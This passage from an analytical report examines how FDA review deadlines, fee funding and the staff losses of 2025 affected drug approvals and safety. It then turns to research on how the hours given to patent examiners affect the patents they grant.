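The table combines figures from the FDA's white paper and GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). A novel drug here means one with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
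|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biologics | 1,277 (1992) | 2,503 (2004) | FDA |
| Staff on all other FDA work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) | GAO |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) | GAO |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) | GAO |
| Median approval time, novel standard drugs | 13 months (1998) | 20 months (2001) | GAO |
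| Standard approvals that came in the first round | 54% (1998) | 37% (2001) | GAO |
| New drugs launched first in the United States | 8% (1980–1992) | 50% (2003–2004) | FDA |

The old backlog disappeared within a few years, according to the FDA. The agency's medians for 1993 are lower than GAO's, at 22.1 months for standard drugs and 13.2 for priority ones, but both sets show a steep fall. Both may exaggerate the fall somewhat, because the drugs the FDA approved in 1993 included some from the old backlog, so the starting figures partly reflect earlier delays.

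The number of reviewers grew much faster than the number of new drugs. The FDA had about 12 review staff for each new application in 1992 and about 23 in 2001. The same people also review trial plans and changes to existing drugs, so each new drug did not necessarily get twice the attention. The FDA reported that applications rose by more than half between 1993 and 2004, but 1993 was an unusually quiet year.

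It is harder to say how much of the improvement the fees caused, because Congress introduced the money and the deadlines together. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) described a study by Michigan and Harvard researchers that found no effect. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) took the more moderate view that staff numbers mattered but approval times were already falling before the law. The opposite change, a loss of staff with the deadlines still in force, came only in 2025.

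Biologics, which are medicines such as vaccines and gene therapies, offer a partial check on what the fees did, because their makers paid the same fees. Their median approval time was 15 months in 1993, 32 in 1995, 12 in 1997 and 22 in 2001. Few biologics are approved in any year, so the median varies widely. FDA officials also told GAO that some companies could not manufacture their products consistently or had left out critical data, and more reviewers would not have solved those problems.

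### Work without a clock lost out

Drug review improved partly by drawing resources from the rest of the FDA. Between 1992 and 2000, drug review gained 1,069 staff, while other programs, including food safety and medical devices, lost 1,165, about 15% of their total. By 2002 the agency was inspecting fewer device manufacturers and had stopped routine inspections of those that made lower-risk products.

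The fee law helped reduce the money available for the FDA's other programs. It set a minimum for the agency's own spending on drug review, and to be sure of meeting it, the FDA regularly spent more than required, by as much as 23% in 1996. Congress also did not fund about $250 million in mandatory pay raises between 1994 and 2001, which would have left less money for the other programs even without the fees.

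Safety work on drugs already on the market was among the areas that lost out. Until 2002, the agency could not use the fees for much of this work. The 2002 renewal allowed about $71 million for it over five years, enough for 100 more staff. Drug companies' reports of serious side effects increased almost ninefold between 1992 and 2004, so these staff had far more to read than their predecessors.

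The staffing figures overstate how much time reviewers had for applications. From 1997, the FDA also promised to answer companies' requests for meetings within 14 days and to hold major meetings within 60. Reviewers told GAO that a full meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, most of it preparation. At 125 hours each, the 1,361 meetings the agency scheduled in 2001 would have occupied more than 100 people all year, though many of the meetings were probably smaller. Some of this work may have saved as much time as it took by improving later applications.

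FDA officials said that reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines. Reviewers of biologics spent about 12 days a year on training and professional development, although the agency recommended 20. Many left for better-paid jobs in industry. The FDA lost 14.1% of its mathematical statisticians a year, compared with 7.3% across the government. It gave about 250 reviewers extra pay to stay, which suggests that trained reviewers were still scarce after the fee money arrived.

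### How to meet a deadline without finishing

The deadlines apply to when the FDA acts on an application, not when it approves the drug. In a performance report on the first years of the program, the FDA said its goals "do not prescribe approval time goals", though it expected faster reviews to bring faster approvals, and at first they did. But an approvable letter also counts as an action, so a team that discovers a problem in the last weeks can send one, meet the deadline and leave the decision for another round of review.

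GAO reported that both the FDA and the industry acknowledged this. The share of approved standard applications that had needed a third round rose from 12% in 1998 to 27% in 2001. Over the same years, the median approval time for novel standard drugs rose from 13 months to 20, although the deadline was getting shorter. The median reached 24.7 months in 2004, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reports Increase in Applications, Decrease in Approval Times for 2004*. A year later, the FDA reported that it had met or exceeded all its review goals for new applications since the program began.

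Many applications had real deficiencies, and a company that needs another trial will take a long time under any rules, so extra rounds don't prove that reviewers were using letters to escape the deadline. The FDA grouped applications by the year it received them and found no clear trend in the share it approved in the first round. Even so, a patient waiting for one of these drugs would have learned little about when it would be approved from the agency's record of meeting its deadlines.

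### Priority review as triage

The FDA gives a drug priority status and a 6-month review deadline if it expects the drug to offer a significant benefit over existing treatments. Of the 905 applications that companies submitted between 1987 and 1994, 17% had this status. After controlling for other differences, GAO found that the FDA approved priority drugs 10 months sooner than standard ones.

This kind of triage sorts products by how much harm a delay would do. In the earlier example of AI models, the reviewers gave most of their hours to the models most likely to have a flaw. At the FDA, a drug for a disease without a good treatment gets the shortest review, even though reviewers may have little experience with similar drugs. That can be the right choice, because patients with no alternative lose most from a delay. But the shortest reviews are not necessarily the easiest. Some reviewers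 told the National Academies that the 6-month reviews put them under more pressure than the 10-month ones.

Priority status also helps less as more drugs receive it. The average number of approvals with priority review more than doubled after 1992, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Novel standard drugs slowed, but the median time for novel priority drugs was still only 6 months in 2004. Priority drugs may have taken reviewers' time from standard drugs, but the extra rounds of review would have slowed standard drugs anyway.

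### Decisions bunch before the deadline

Once a review has missed its deadline, the FDA has less reason to hurry, since the drug can no longer count toward the 90% goal. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, therefore expected a surge of approvals just before the deadline and a drop just after it. When Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this on 313 new drugs, they found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the last two months before a deadline.

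In a larger 2012 study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tracked the reviews of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review, allowing for staff numbers and for differences between the 50 largest companies. For priority drugs under the new law, the estimated chance in the sixth month was eight times the chance in the fourth and almost twelve times the chance in the eighth. Before the law, the estimated chance was lower in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth.

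The peak in the chance of approval for standard drugs came two months earlier when the deadline did, which is the best evidence that the deadline caused it. Under the 12-month deadline, the relative chance of approval was 0.4 in the tenth month and 11.7 in the twelfth. Under the 10-month deadline, the tenth-month figure rose to 7.8 and the twelfth-month figure fell to 3.8. The drop after the deadline was less distinct with the 10-month limit, and the difference between the tenth month and the next two was not statistically significant.

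The estimates also show smaller peaks three months after some deadlines, in the ninth month for priority drugs and the thirteenth for standard drugs on the 10-month clock. The FDA could extend a deadline by three months if a company sent major new material shortly before it, so the reviewers of these drugs were probably working to the extended deadline.

### The dispute over safety

Bunching would be harmless if reviewers only made the same decisions a week earlier. To check for harm, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

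The FDA checked Carpenter's data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said "a whole bunch" were missing from the agency's own records. He published the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News gives the corrected results in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines, 15% later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

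The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings can change the result substantially. The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups to three, from nearly five, which is still a large difference if the groups are otherwise comparable.

The 2012 study used 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. For near-deadline drugs, the odds ratio was 3.27 for new black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs also had significantly more safety alerts. They more often had a dosage form taken off the market, but that difference could easily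 have been due to chance.

Carpenter and colleagues suggested that the harm came from rushing the last steps of a review, when reviewers settle the wording of the label and the agency consults outside advisers about difficult drugs. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of too little time for both. Drugs under the deadlines were significantly less likely to have gone before an advisory committee than drugs from before the law. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely than others to have gone before one, but that result was significant in only one of two models. The researchers said they had not tested the explanation directly. If it is right, some of the later black-box warnings corrected labels that the FDA should have written more carefully, though it was right to approve the drugs.

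Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, rejected the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 study had left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding plausible confounders, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Neither side was disinterested, since the economists worked for the agency under criticism and Carpenter was defending his own research. A result that stops being significant after a few reasonable changes is weak evidence of harm. But with so few withdrawals and warnings, a study could also miss a real effect.

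Even with better records, the comparison could mislead, because drugs approved at different times may differ in other ways. A drug approved long after its first deadline has often been through another round of review, in which the company may have supplied a new trial or new analyses. It could be safer because the FDA had more evidence rather than because reviewers were less rushed. A drug approved early may simply have been an easy case. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on several characteristics to make the groups more alike, but they accepted that no such method can rule out every hidden difference.

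Later research supports a broader link between speed and safety problems. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (2019) cites studies that linked faster approvals to more safety events after release. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) cites a similar pattern for drugs approved through the FDA's expedited pathways. But companies often need fewer and shorter trials for these pathways, so the pattern could result from more limited evidence rather than deadlines. The bunching of decisions is well established, but whether it harmed patients is still contested.

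### Deadlines or hours

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn also found that the length of a review did not itself predict safety problems. This suggests that the problems come from the deadline itself and from what reviewers leave unfinished when it arrives. A shortage of reviewer hours does not seem to be the whole explanation, because drugs with longer reviews might then be expected to turn out safer. Giving every drug two more months might therefore just delay the rush.

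But the length of a review is a poor measure of the attention a drug receives. An application can sit untouched for months, while a large team can put thousands of hours into a 6-month review. Difficult drugs also tend to take longer, and any extra risk they carry could hide the benefit of a longer review. A proper test would need records of the hours reviewers spent on each drug.

The results for priority drugs are similarly ambiguous. In the 2012 study, these drugs had the shortest review deadline but no clear excess of warnings or withdrawals. That is mildly reassuring about short reviews, but the FDA may have assigned more staff to these drugs, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

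In Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, which predates the correction, Carpenter proposed keeping the deadlines but making them more flexible, along with "stable growth in FDA resources". Extra staff would help with the cause he suspected if they let a team start on the label earlier, but would help less if the team was waiting for the company's last results.

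### What patients lose by waiting

A slow review also harms patients, but the harm is harder to see. A withdrawn drug can be identified, and doctors may have reported deaths among patients who took it, but nobody files a report on a patient who died during the 27 months before a useful drug won approval. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too slow, which the deadlines help to counter. At a public meeting held by the FDA (2005), a speaker recalled that by the 1980s critics of the agency were arguing that the harm from delay outweighed its benefits.

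As a rough calculation, suppose that the corrected figures are right, that hurry caused the whole difference, and that two more months of review would have removed it. The extra time would then have prevented about 9 safety problems among the 88 near-deadline drugs. Delaying all 88 by two months would have meant losing 176 drug-months of access, or about 20 for each problem avoided. That trade-off might be good for a fifth treatment for high blood pressure but terrible for the first effective treatment for a fatal disease. If hurry caused only part of the difference, more drug-months would be lost for each problem avoided.

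A safety withdrawal can represent a great deal of harm. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each one was accompanied by about 30,000 additional reports in the FDA's side-effect database of events associated with a patient's death. They called the figure only suggestive, because a report does not establish that the drug was responsible and many side effects go unreported. They also quoted an AIDS activist who regretted that the campaign for faster access had put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

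Overall withdrawal rates do not show that the 1992 law made drugs much more dangerous. The FDA had withdrawn 6 of the 193 novel drugs it approved in the eight years before the fees (3.10%) and 9 of the 259 it approved in the eight years after (3.47%). GAO described this as an increase, but one fewer withdrawal would have eliminated it. GAO also reported a rise from 1.56% for drugs approved between 1993 and 1996 to 5.34% for those approved in the next four years. The FDA objected that these figures, too, rested on very few withdrawals.

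Even a real increase could have had another cause. When other countries got new drugs first, their patients were the first to suffer rare side effects, and the FDA could learn from those cases while it was still reviewing the drugs. By the late 1990s, about half of the new drugs the FDA approved came out first in the United States, so problems more often appeared first in American patients. Faster access therefore exposed them to unknown risks earlier, even if reviewers were as careful as before.

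For almost two years from spring 2008, the FDA let reviewers miss their deadlines when the workload was too heavy. They still met their deadlines for almost two-thirds of the novel drugs approved in 2009, according to Pink Sheet's *NME Approvals Dropped In 2005, While Review Times Remained Stable*, which links to a later report on that period. The agency could evidently relax deadlines for some drugs without delaying all of them.

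## US drug regulation after the staff losses of 2025

The FDA gained both reviewers and deadlines in the 1990s, so it was hard to tell which had sped up drug review. In 2025 it lost staff while the deadlines stayed the same. That change comes closer to testing what an overloaded agency protects, although the people who left were far from a random sample.

In March 2025, the US health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA and said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, describes a mass exodus through early retirement offers as well as layoffs. In November 2026, the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions.

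A hiring freeze kept the FDA from advertising jobs to outsiders. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, which covers October 2024 to September 2025, the agency filled only 17 of the 44 drug review posts it had promised to fill that year. It could have afforded to fill the other 27. The FDA has to keep some money in reserve, but it collected $98 million more in drug company fees than it spent, enough to pay about 415 people at its average cost of $236,000 each.

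### Which offices lost time

The FDA records how much staff time each office spends on the fee-supported drug review program. The table converts that time into full-time posts.

| Office | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Drugs | 1,334 | 1,313 | −2% |
| Therapeutic Products (cell and gene therapies) | 267 | 300 | +12% |
| Surveillance and Epidemiology (drug safety) | 266 | 268 | +1% |
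| Executive Programs (support for the drug center) | 65 | 52 | −21% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations (inspections) | 155 | 128 | −18% |

Across the drug and biologics centers, staff time on the program rose by about 1% despite the mass departures. Many people left partway through the year, so the total may include their earlier work, and remaining staff may have moved to the program from other work. The FDA reported unusually high attrition and the loss of "some review capacity". Losing an experienced reviewer can also reduce capacity by more than the hours lost, because a replacement needs training and works more slowly at first.

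The agency also publishes an estimate of the attention each application receives, which most oversight bodies do not. In the three years to September 2025, reviewing a new drug or biologic took an average of 7,849 staff hours, or nearly four years of one person's work. Other new drug applications, such as those for new forms of existing drugs, took an average of 2,922 hours. These averages were 131 and 53 hours higher, respectively, than in the three years to September 2024.

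The two three-year averages both include 2023 and 2024, so the difference between them comes from replacing 2022 with 2025. Multiplying each average by the number of applications suggests that the FDA spent about 20,000 more hours on new drugs and biologics in 2025 than in 2022. It received almost the same number of applications in both years (75 and 76), so reviewers do not seem to have spent less time on each application in 2025 than in 2022. They may have spent less than in 2024, because a three-year average hides most of what happens in a single year.

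These reviews take up little of the program's time. At the average rates, the 157 original applications of fiscal 2025 would need about 830,000 hours, the work of 400 full-time staff. The two centers devote the equivalent of about 4,600 full-time staff to the program. The rest of the time goes to trial plans, meetings, changes to approved drugs, safety monitoring and administration. Some of the people doing this work could not review a new drug, but an agency determined to meet its deadlines can take time from a lot of other work.

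### The application deadlines mostly held

The FDA met 8 of its 10 review goals for fiscal 2025, according to preliminary figures, compared with all 10 the year before. Each goal requires it to act on 90% of a certain kind of submission by the deadline. Both misses were in categories so small that one late decision put the agency below 90%. It acted on time in six of seven cases in one and five of six in the other.

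Counting all decisions gives a better comparison. The FDA acted on time in 2,219 of 2,283 cases from fiscal 2025 (97.2%) and in 3,585 of 3,691 from fiscal 2024 (97.1%). The preliminary 2024 results also showed a missed goal, but the agency met it after finishing the remaining reviews.

The 2025 figures may still be too favorable. They leave out submissions that were pending and not yet due, and reviewers had acted on only 4 of the 30 standard applications for new drugs and biologics. Most of the others had deadlines in fiscal 2026, after the agency had spent much longer without the people it lost. Determining whether the losses eventually slowed drug review will require the final figures.

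The deadline still strongly influences when the FDA finishes its reviews, according to the agency's list of approvals. For a standard new drug or biologic, the FDA has 10 months from the end of a 60-day filing period, or about 12 months from submission. By the end of September 2025, it had approved 22 such applications from fiscal 2024 and 2025 in their first round of review. Nineteen of those approvals came between 11.5 and 12.0 months after submission, one came earlier, and two came late.

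### Meetings were already late

The FDA also has procedural goals for its meetings with companies, its written advice and its answers to certain requests. It was meeting 24 of the 31 that applied in fiscal 2025, compared with 25 of 32 a year earlier. It missed seven each year, and five were the same. The agency was already missing those five before the staff losses, so the losses cannot explain why it started missing them.

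Companies request Type B meetings with the FDA at set stages of a drug's development. The FDA scheduled 83% of these meetings on time, up from 80%, and the total it scheduled rose from 829 to 905. When it gave written advice instead of a meeting, the share that arrived on time fell from 89% to 85%. The share of timely replies to companies whose trials it had halted also fell, from 91% to 89%, which the FDA blamed on the loss of reviewers.

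How often the FDA responds on time is a poor measure of how good its advice is. A company can get an on-time answer on day 59 and still run the wrong trial because the answer was vague. Bilodeau describes more difficult dealings between drug developers and the FDA, which could reflect worse advice, changes in policy, or changes in the people giving the advice.

### What slipped

The staff losses most clearly damaged work that no particular applicant was waiting for. A public workshop on drug manufacturing took place in September 2025 instead of May because the original speakers and policy staff had lost their jobs or left. The agency also missed its deadline for a strategy on new manufacturing methods, although staff had finished drafting it in June. An outside assessment of hiring came out almost two months late because of staff departures.

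All of these had deadlines too, so a deadline alone did not protect them. But a late workshop doesn't keep a drug off the market, and no company can complain that its own application was delayed. The harm comes later, when companies design trials or factories without the guidance they might have had.

Some of the FDA's work has no performance goal. The agency says that its performance report leaves out "significant components" of the workload, including plans for human trials, changes to labels and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. If reviewers read trial plans less carefully, the trials would still begin on time, because they go ahead unless the FDA objects, and the performance figures would be no worse.

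The staff losses probably weakened inspections. The inspection office spent 18% less time on the drug program, even though the health department had said it would spare inspectors. The FDA may have inspected fewer factories or inspected them less thoroughly, although better targeting could have offset part of the loss. In August 2026, FDA leaders argued for overhauling inspections, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

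Monitoring of drugs already on sale does not fit the same pattern. The drug center's main safety office spent as much time on the program as before, and the biologics office that covers statistics and safety spent about 24% more. Both offices also help with new applications, so these figures do not measure how much time went to drugs already in use. Still, they do not support the idea that the FDA reduced its safety staff to meet review deadlines in 2025.

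### Follow-up studies were late long before 2025

The FDA often approves a drug on the condition that the company studies it further. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes the case of Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Experts at the agency argued against approving it, partly because there was little safety data. The FDA approved it in 2021 and required a safety study. By autumn 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of the 300 patients it needed.

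Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that Tavneos had possibly or probably caused. Liver damage was one of the side effects the study was meant to investigate. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the drug's approval. Tavneos is an extreme case, but Hilzenrath found from the FDA's data that hundreds of required studies were behind schedule.

The problem is much older than the staff losses, as earlier counts show.

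- Before Congress let the FDA compel these studies, companies had not started more than 1,000 of them, over half of those the agency expected. By 2011 the figure was 775, or about 44%, according to NHPR (2013).
- Of 614 studies that the FDA ordered in 2009 and 2010, companies never started 20% and delayed another 9%, according to an analysis described by Reuters Health.
- NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) examined studies meant to confirm that drugs approved on early evidence really work. Among those still outstanding, 50 (42%) had started more than a year after approval or had not started at all. Four had not started after more than ten years.

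These counts cover different kinds of study and define lateness differently, so they cannot show whether the problem has grown. But they make it very unlikely that the 2025 departures were its main cause.

Weak enforcement explains the delays better than a shortage of reviewers does. The companies carry out the studies, and a company already selling a drug may have little to gain from a result that could restrict its use. Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* describes a poor record of enforcing companies' obligations. The improvement after Congress gave the FDA more power also suggests that authority mattered, though 44% of studies had still not started.

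More staff could notice sooner that a study had stalled and press the company to fix it, but they could not enroll the other 279 patients in the Tavneos study. The FDA's strongest threat is to take the drug off the market, which may hurt patients who depend on it, so the agency has a reason to hesitate however many people it employs.

The FDA's deadlines also cover the wrong part of the process. The agency has goals for telling companies, several weeks before a decision, which follow-up studies it expects to require. For priority drugs and biologics from fiscal 2025, it had met them in 8 of 10 cases. None of the program's review or procedural goals measures whether companies finish the studies.

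### A promise of reviews in one to two months

In June 2025, when the FDA was already short of staff, Commissioner Marty Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised much faster reviews for selected drugs, with decisions in one to two months. The FDA chose the drugs for medical need and for their contribution to national priorities, such as manufacturing more medicine in the United States. A drug could therefore be reviewed ahead of others for reasons that had little to do with how much patients would lose by waiting.

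The best argument for the program is that an application spends much of its time waiting. If specialists from every discipline read it at the same time and meet to settle their differences, they may reach the same decision months earlier without doing less work. Patients would get good drugs sooner, and companies would also learn earlier if a drug was bad.

But faster reviews still take staff time. At the average of 7,849 hours per new drug, a two-month review would occupy about 23 people full time, and a one-month review would occupy 45. The usual eight-month review of a priority drug takes the equivalent of about six full-time people. Ten two-month reviews at once would need some 230 people, equal to more than a sixth of the Office of New Drugs, although other offices would supply some of them. Unless those people had time to spare, other applications would have to wait or get less attention.

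Reviewers would also have less time to settle the wording of the label or consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that these steps already suffered before ordinary deadlines. The FDA could have limited the program to simple applications, which might need far fewer hours than average. Instead, it selects drugs for their importance to national policy, which doesn't indicate how easy they are to review.

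The FDA had quietly shelved the program by November 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) and RAPS's *This Week*. Makary had already resigned, which may explain the decision, so it doesn't prove that the program had failed or that the agency lacked the staff for it. The FDA also appeared to have paused publishing the letters in which it explains why it will not approve a drug. Those letters give outsiders one of their few chances to judge the quality of a review rather than its speed.

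### Elsa and the hours per review

Makary also promoted Elsa, an AI assistant that the FDA gave its staff in June 2025 to help them read, write and summarize documents. Such a tool could make up for some of the departures if it saves reviewers a lot of time. The published figures do not show such a saving, since average hours per application rose slightly in the year Elsa arrived.

But those figures could easily miss a real saving, because Elsa was available for only the last four of the 36 months in the average. If it cut the work on a new drug by 10% from its first day, that would have lowered the three-year average by only about 1%, or 87 hours, which is less than the 131 hours by which the average rose for other reasons. A fair test would compare similar applications reviewed with and without Elsa, and count the time reviewers spent checking its summaries as well as the time they saved.

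The push for new technology also disrupted other plans. During fiscal 2025 the FDA was merging its separate computer systems on the commissioner's orders, and it stopped updating its published data and technology strategy, saying the document would quickly become obsolete. In September 2026 it named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

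### Turnover at the top

The FDA lost leaders as well as reviewers. *The week in charts* (Gardner, 2026) calls the turnover in its highest ranks unprecedented. On December 1, 2026, Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Donald Trump's term. In *Federal Service* (2026), former commissioner Rob Califf links the state of the workforce to both the job cuts and political interference in the agency's decisions.

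Leadership changes can delay work even when reviewers have finished their part. For example, the FDA missed its 2025 deadline for guidance on a statistical method for clinical trials. It attributed the delay to the need for several of its offices to coordinate their review and for the health department to clear the document, while the FDA was balancing many policy priorities. More reviewers might have helped with the coordination, but not with the department's clearance.

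## Patent examiners: how hours per application affect what is granted

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office spends about 19 hours on an application, and the office cuts that time with each promotion. Researchers can follow the same examiner through several cuts and compare the decisions to see how reviewers decide when they have less time for each item. They could learn little about this from the FDA's staff losses in 2025, which barely changed that agency's average hours per application.

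### From application to patent

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define the exclusive rights the applicant wants. The examiner reads the claims and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, applications and publications that might show the invention is not new. Applicants must disclose any relevant prior art they know about, but they have no duty to look for it, and most don't, according to legal scholar Mark Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001).

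An examiner can reject some claims without a search, for example because the application doesn't explain the invention properly. To reject a claim for lack of novelty, the examiner needs one earlier document that covers the whole invention. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer, because the examiner has to combine several documents that each cover part of the invention, then argue that a skilled person would have found the combination obvious.

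The examiner sets out any rejections in a letter, and the applicant amends the claims or argues against the rejections. This may go on for several rounds. Even a "final" rejection doesn't end the process, because the applicant can ask for more examination or file again.

The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject it must grant the patent. The default for new drugs is the opposite. Examiners must also give written reasons for rejecting an application but not for allowing one. If an examiner runs out of time before finding a document that justifies rejection, the applicant gets a patent.

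### How the office allots hours

The Patent Office sets the expected hours for an application according to its technology and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale (GS-7 is junior, GS-14 senior). Most of these allotments hardly changed between 1976 and 2014, apart from two hours the office added to every application in 2010. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%, on the reasonable assumption that experienced examiners work faster.

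Examiners earn credit for the applications they dispose of, and the hours allotted per application determine how many they must finish. In 80 hours of examining applications for simple tools, a GS-7 examiner would have to finish about four and a GS-14 examiner about eight. Examiners can spend more time on a difficult application only by spending less on others. Lemley points out that the credits also favor persistent applicants, because granting the patent is the only sure way for an examiner to close a case.

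One examiner told consultants in 2010 that there was "not enough time to do a proper job on a case". Examiners stand to gain from lighter workloads, so their complaints are weak evidence on their own.

### The same examiner with fewer hours

Law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman tested the complaint in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), a working paper that became a journal article in 2017. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, to about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, allowing for year-to-year changes across the office, so differences between strict and lenient examiners could not produce the result.

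The table gives the hours for one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the grant rate was than at GS-7.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
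| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Across all grades, examiners granted 68% of applications, so the 19-point gap between the lowest and highest grades is about 28% of the average grant rate. The effect on the whole office would be smaller, because examiners below GS-14 handle most applications. Frakes and Wasserman calculated that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or roughly 20%, and the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

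Examiners also seemed to search less after promotion. In the patents they granted at GS-14, the share of prior art cited by the examiner was 4 percentage points lower than at GS-7, against an average of 55%. The share of their rejections based on obviousness, the most time-consuming ground, fell by 4.4 points from an average of 45%. Both changes are small compared with the rise in the grant rate, though neither measure shows how thorough a search was.

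### Were the extra patents bad ones?

A higher grant rate could be correct, since junior examiners might be rejecting good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. To test the quality of the extra patents, they measured how often owners paid the fees that keep a patent in force. For patents that the same examiner granted at GS-14 instead of GS-7, the renewal rate was 22 percentage points lower after four years and 42 points lower after eight.

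The eight-year result is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. On the study's figures, examiners would grant about 54% of applications at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 are extra. Even if owners abandoned all of these and renewed all the others, the renewal rate would fall by only about 26 points. The eight-year data also cover only patents from 2002 to 2005, a short period for separating the effect of promotions from other changes.

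Other measures of quality gave weaker results. Later patents cited patents granted by GS-11 examiners more often than those granted by GS-7 examiners, but citations then fell with each promotion and were back to about the GS-7 level by GS-14. Renewals and citations also reflect a patent's value, which is an imperfect guide to its validity because a valid patent can be worthless.

Foreign patent offices provide a better test of validity. Frakes and Wasserman (2019, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*) examined about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. Inventions approved by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved there than those approved by GS-7 examiners. Standards differ somewhat between countries, but that alone would not make the foreign offices disagree more often with US examiners after they are promoted.

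### Experience, supervision or time

Examiners at higher grades usually have more experience, which might make them more generous. Adjusting for experience reduces the gap in grant rates between GS-7 and GS-14 from 19.0 percentage points to 10.8. Experience is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because examiners became stricter the longer they stayed at one grade. Their grant rate jumped when they reached GS-14, then was 2 points lower by their fifth or sixth year there and 7 points lower from the ninth year on. Rising pay doesn't fit this pattern either, because examiners continue to get raises within a grade while their grant rate falls.

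Supervisors assign applications within each small technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners are unlikely to receive easier ones. The share of applications from large companies also stayed the same from GS-12 upward, but it rose slightly across the lower grades, which makes the comparisons with GS-7 less reliable.

Looser supervision is harder to rule out as a cause. Until GS-13, a senior colleague must approve everything an examiner does. The examiner then gains authority to sign first letters alone and, at GS-14, to sign everything. Frakes and Wasserman note that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision did not change. Supervisors may still have checked less in practice, but they would have had to relax at each promotion and then gradually become stricter again, which seems unlikely. Obviousness rejections also fell more than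 the quicker kinds, as expected if examiners were short of time.

The table supports the supervision explanation more than this defense suggests. After allowing for experience, 5.8 of the 10.8 points come from the last two promotions, the ones that reduce supervision, and only 5 come from the first four. Yet in compound tools, the first four promotions remove almost eight hours per application, while the last two remove less than two. Losing an hour may do more damage when few are left. Even so, the two explanations are hard to separate at the top of the scale, and weaker supervision may well account for part of the 10.8 points.

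The patent office also has a financial incentive to grant patents, which giving examiners more hours would not remove. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the office gets much of its money from fees on issued patents, and that research had found it granted more patents when its budget was tight.

### A second test with drug patents

Drug companies usually patent a new drug's active ingredient first and may later patent other features, such as a slow-release version. Because these secondary patents expire after the first one, they can keep cheaper generic copies off the market for longer.

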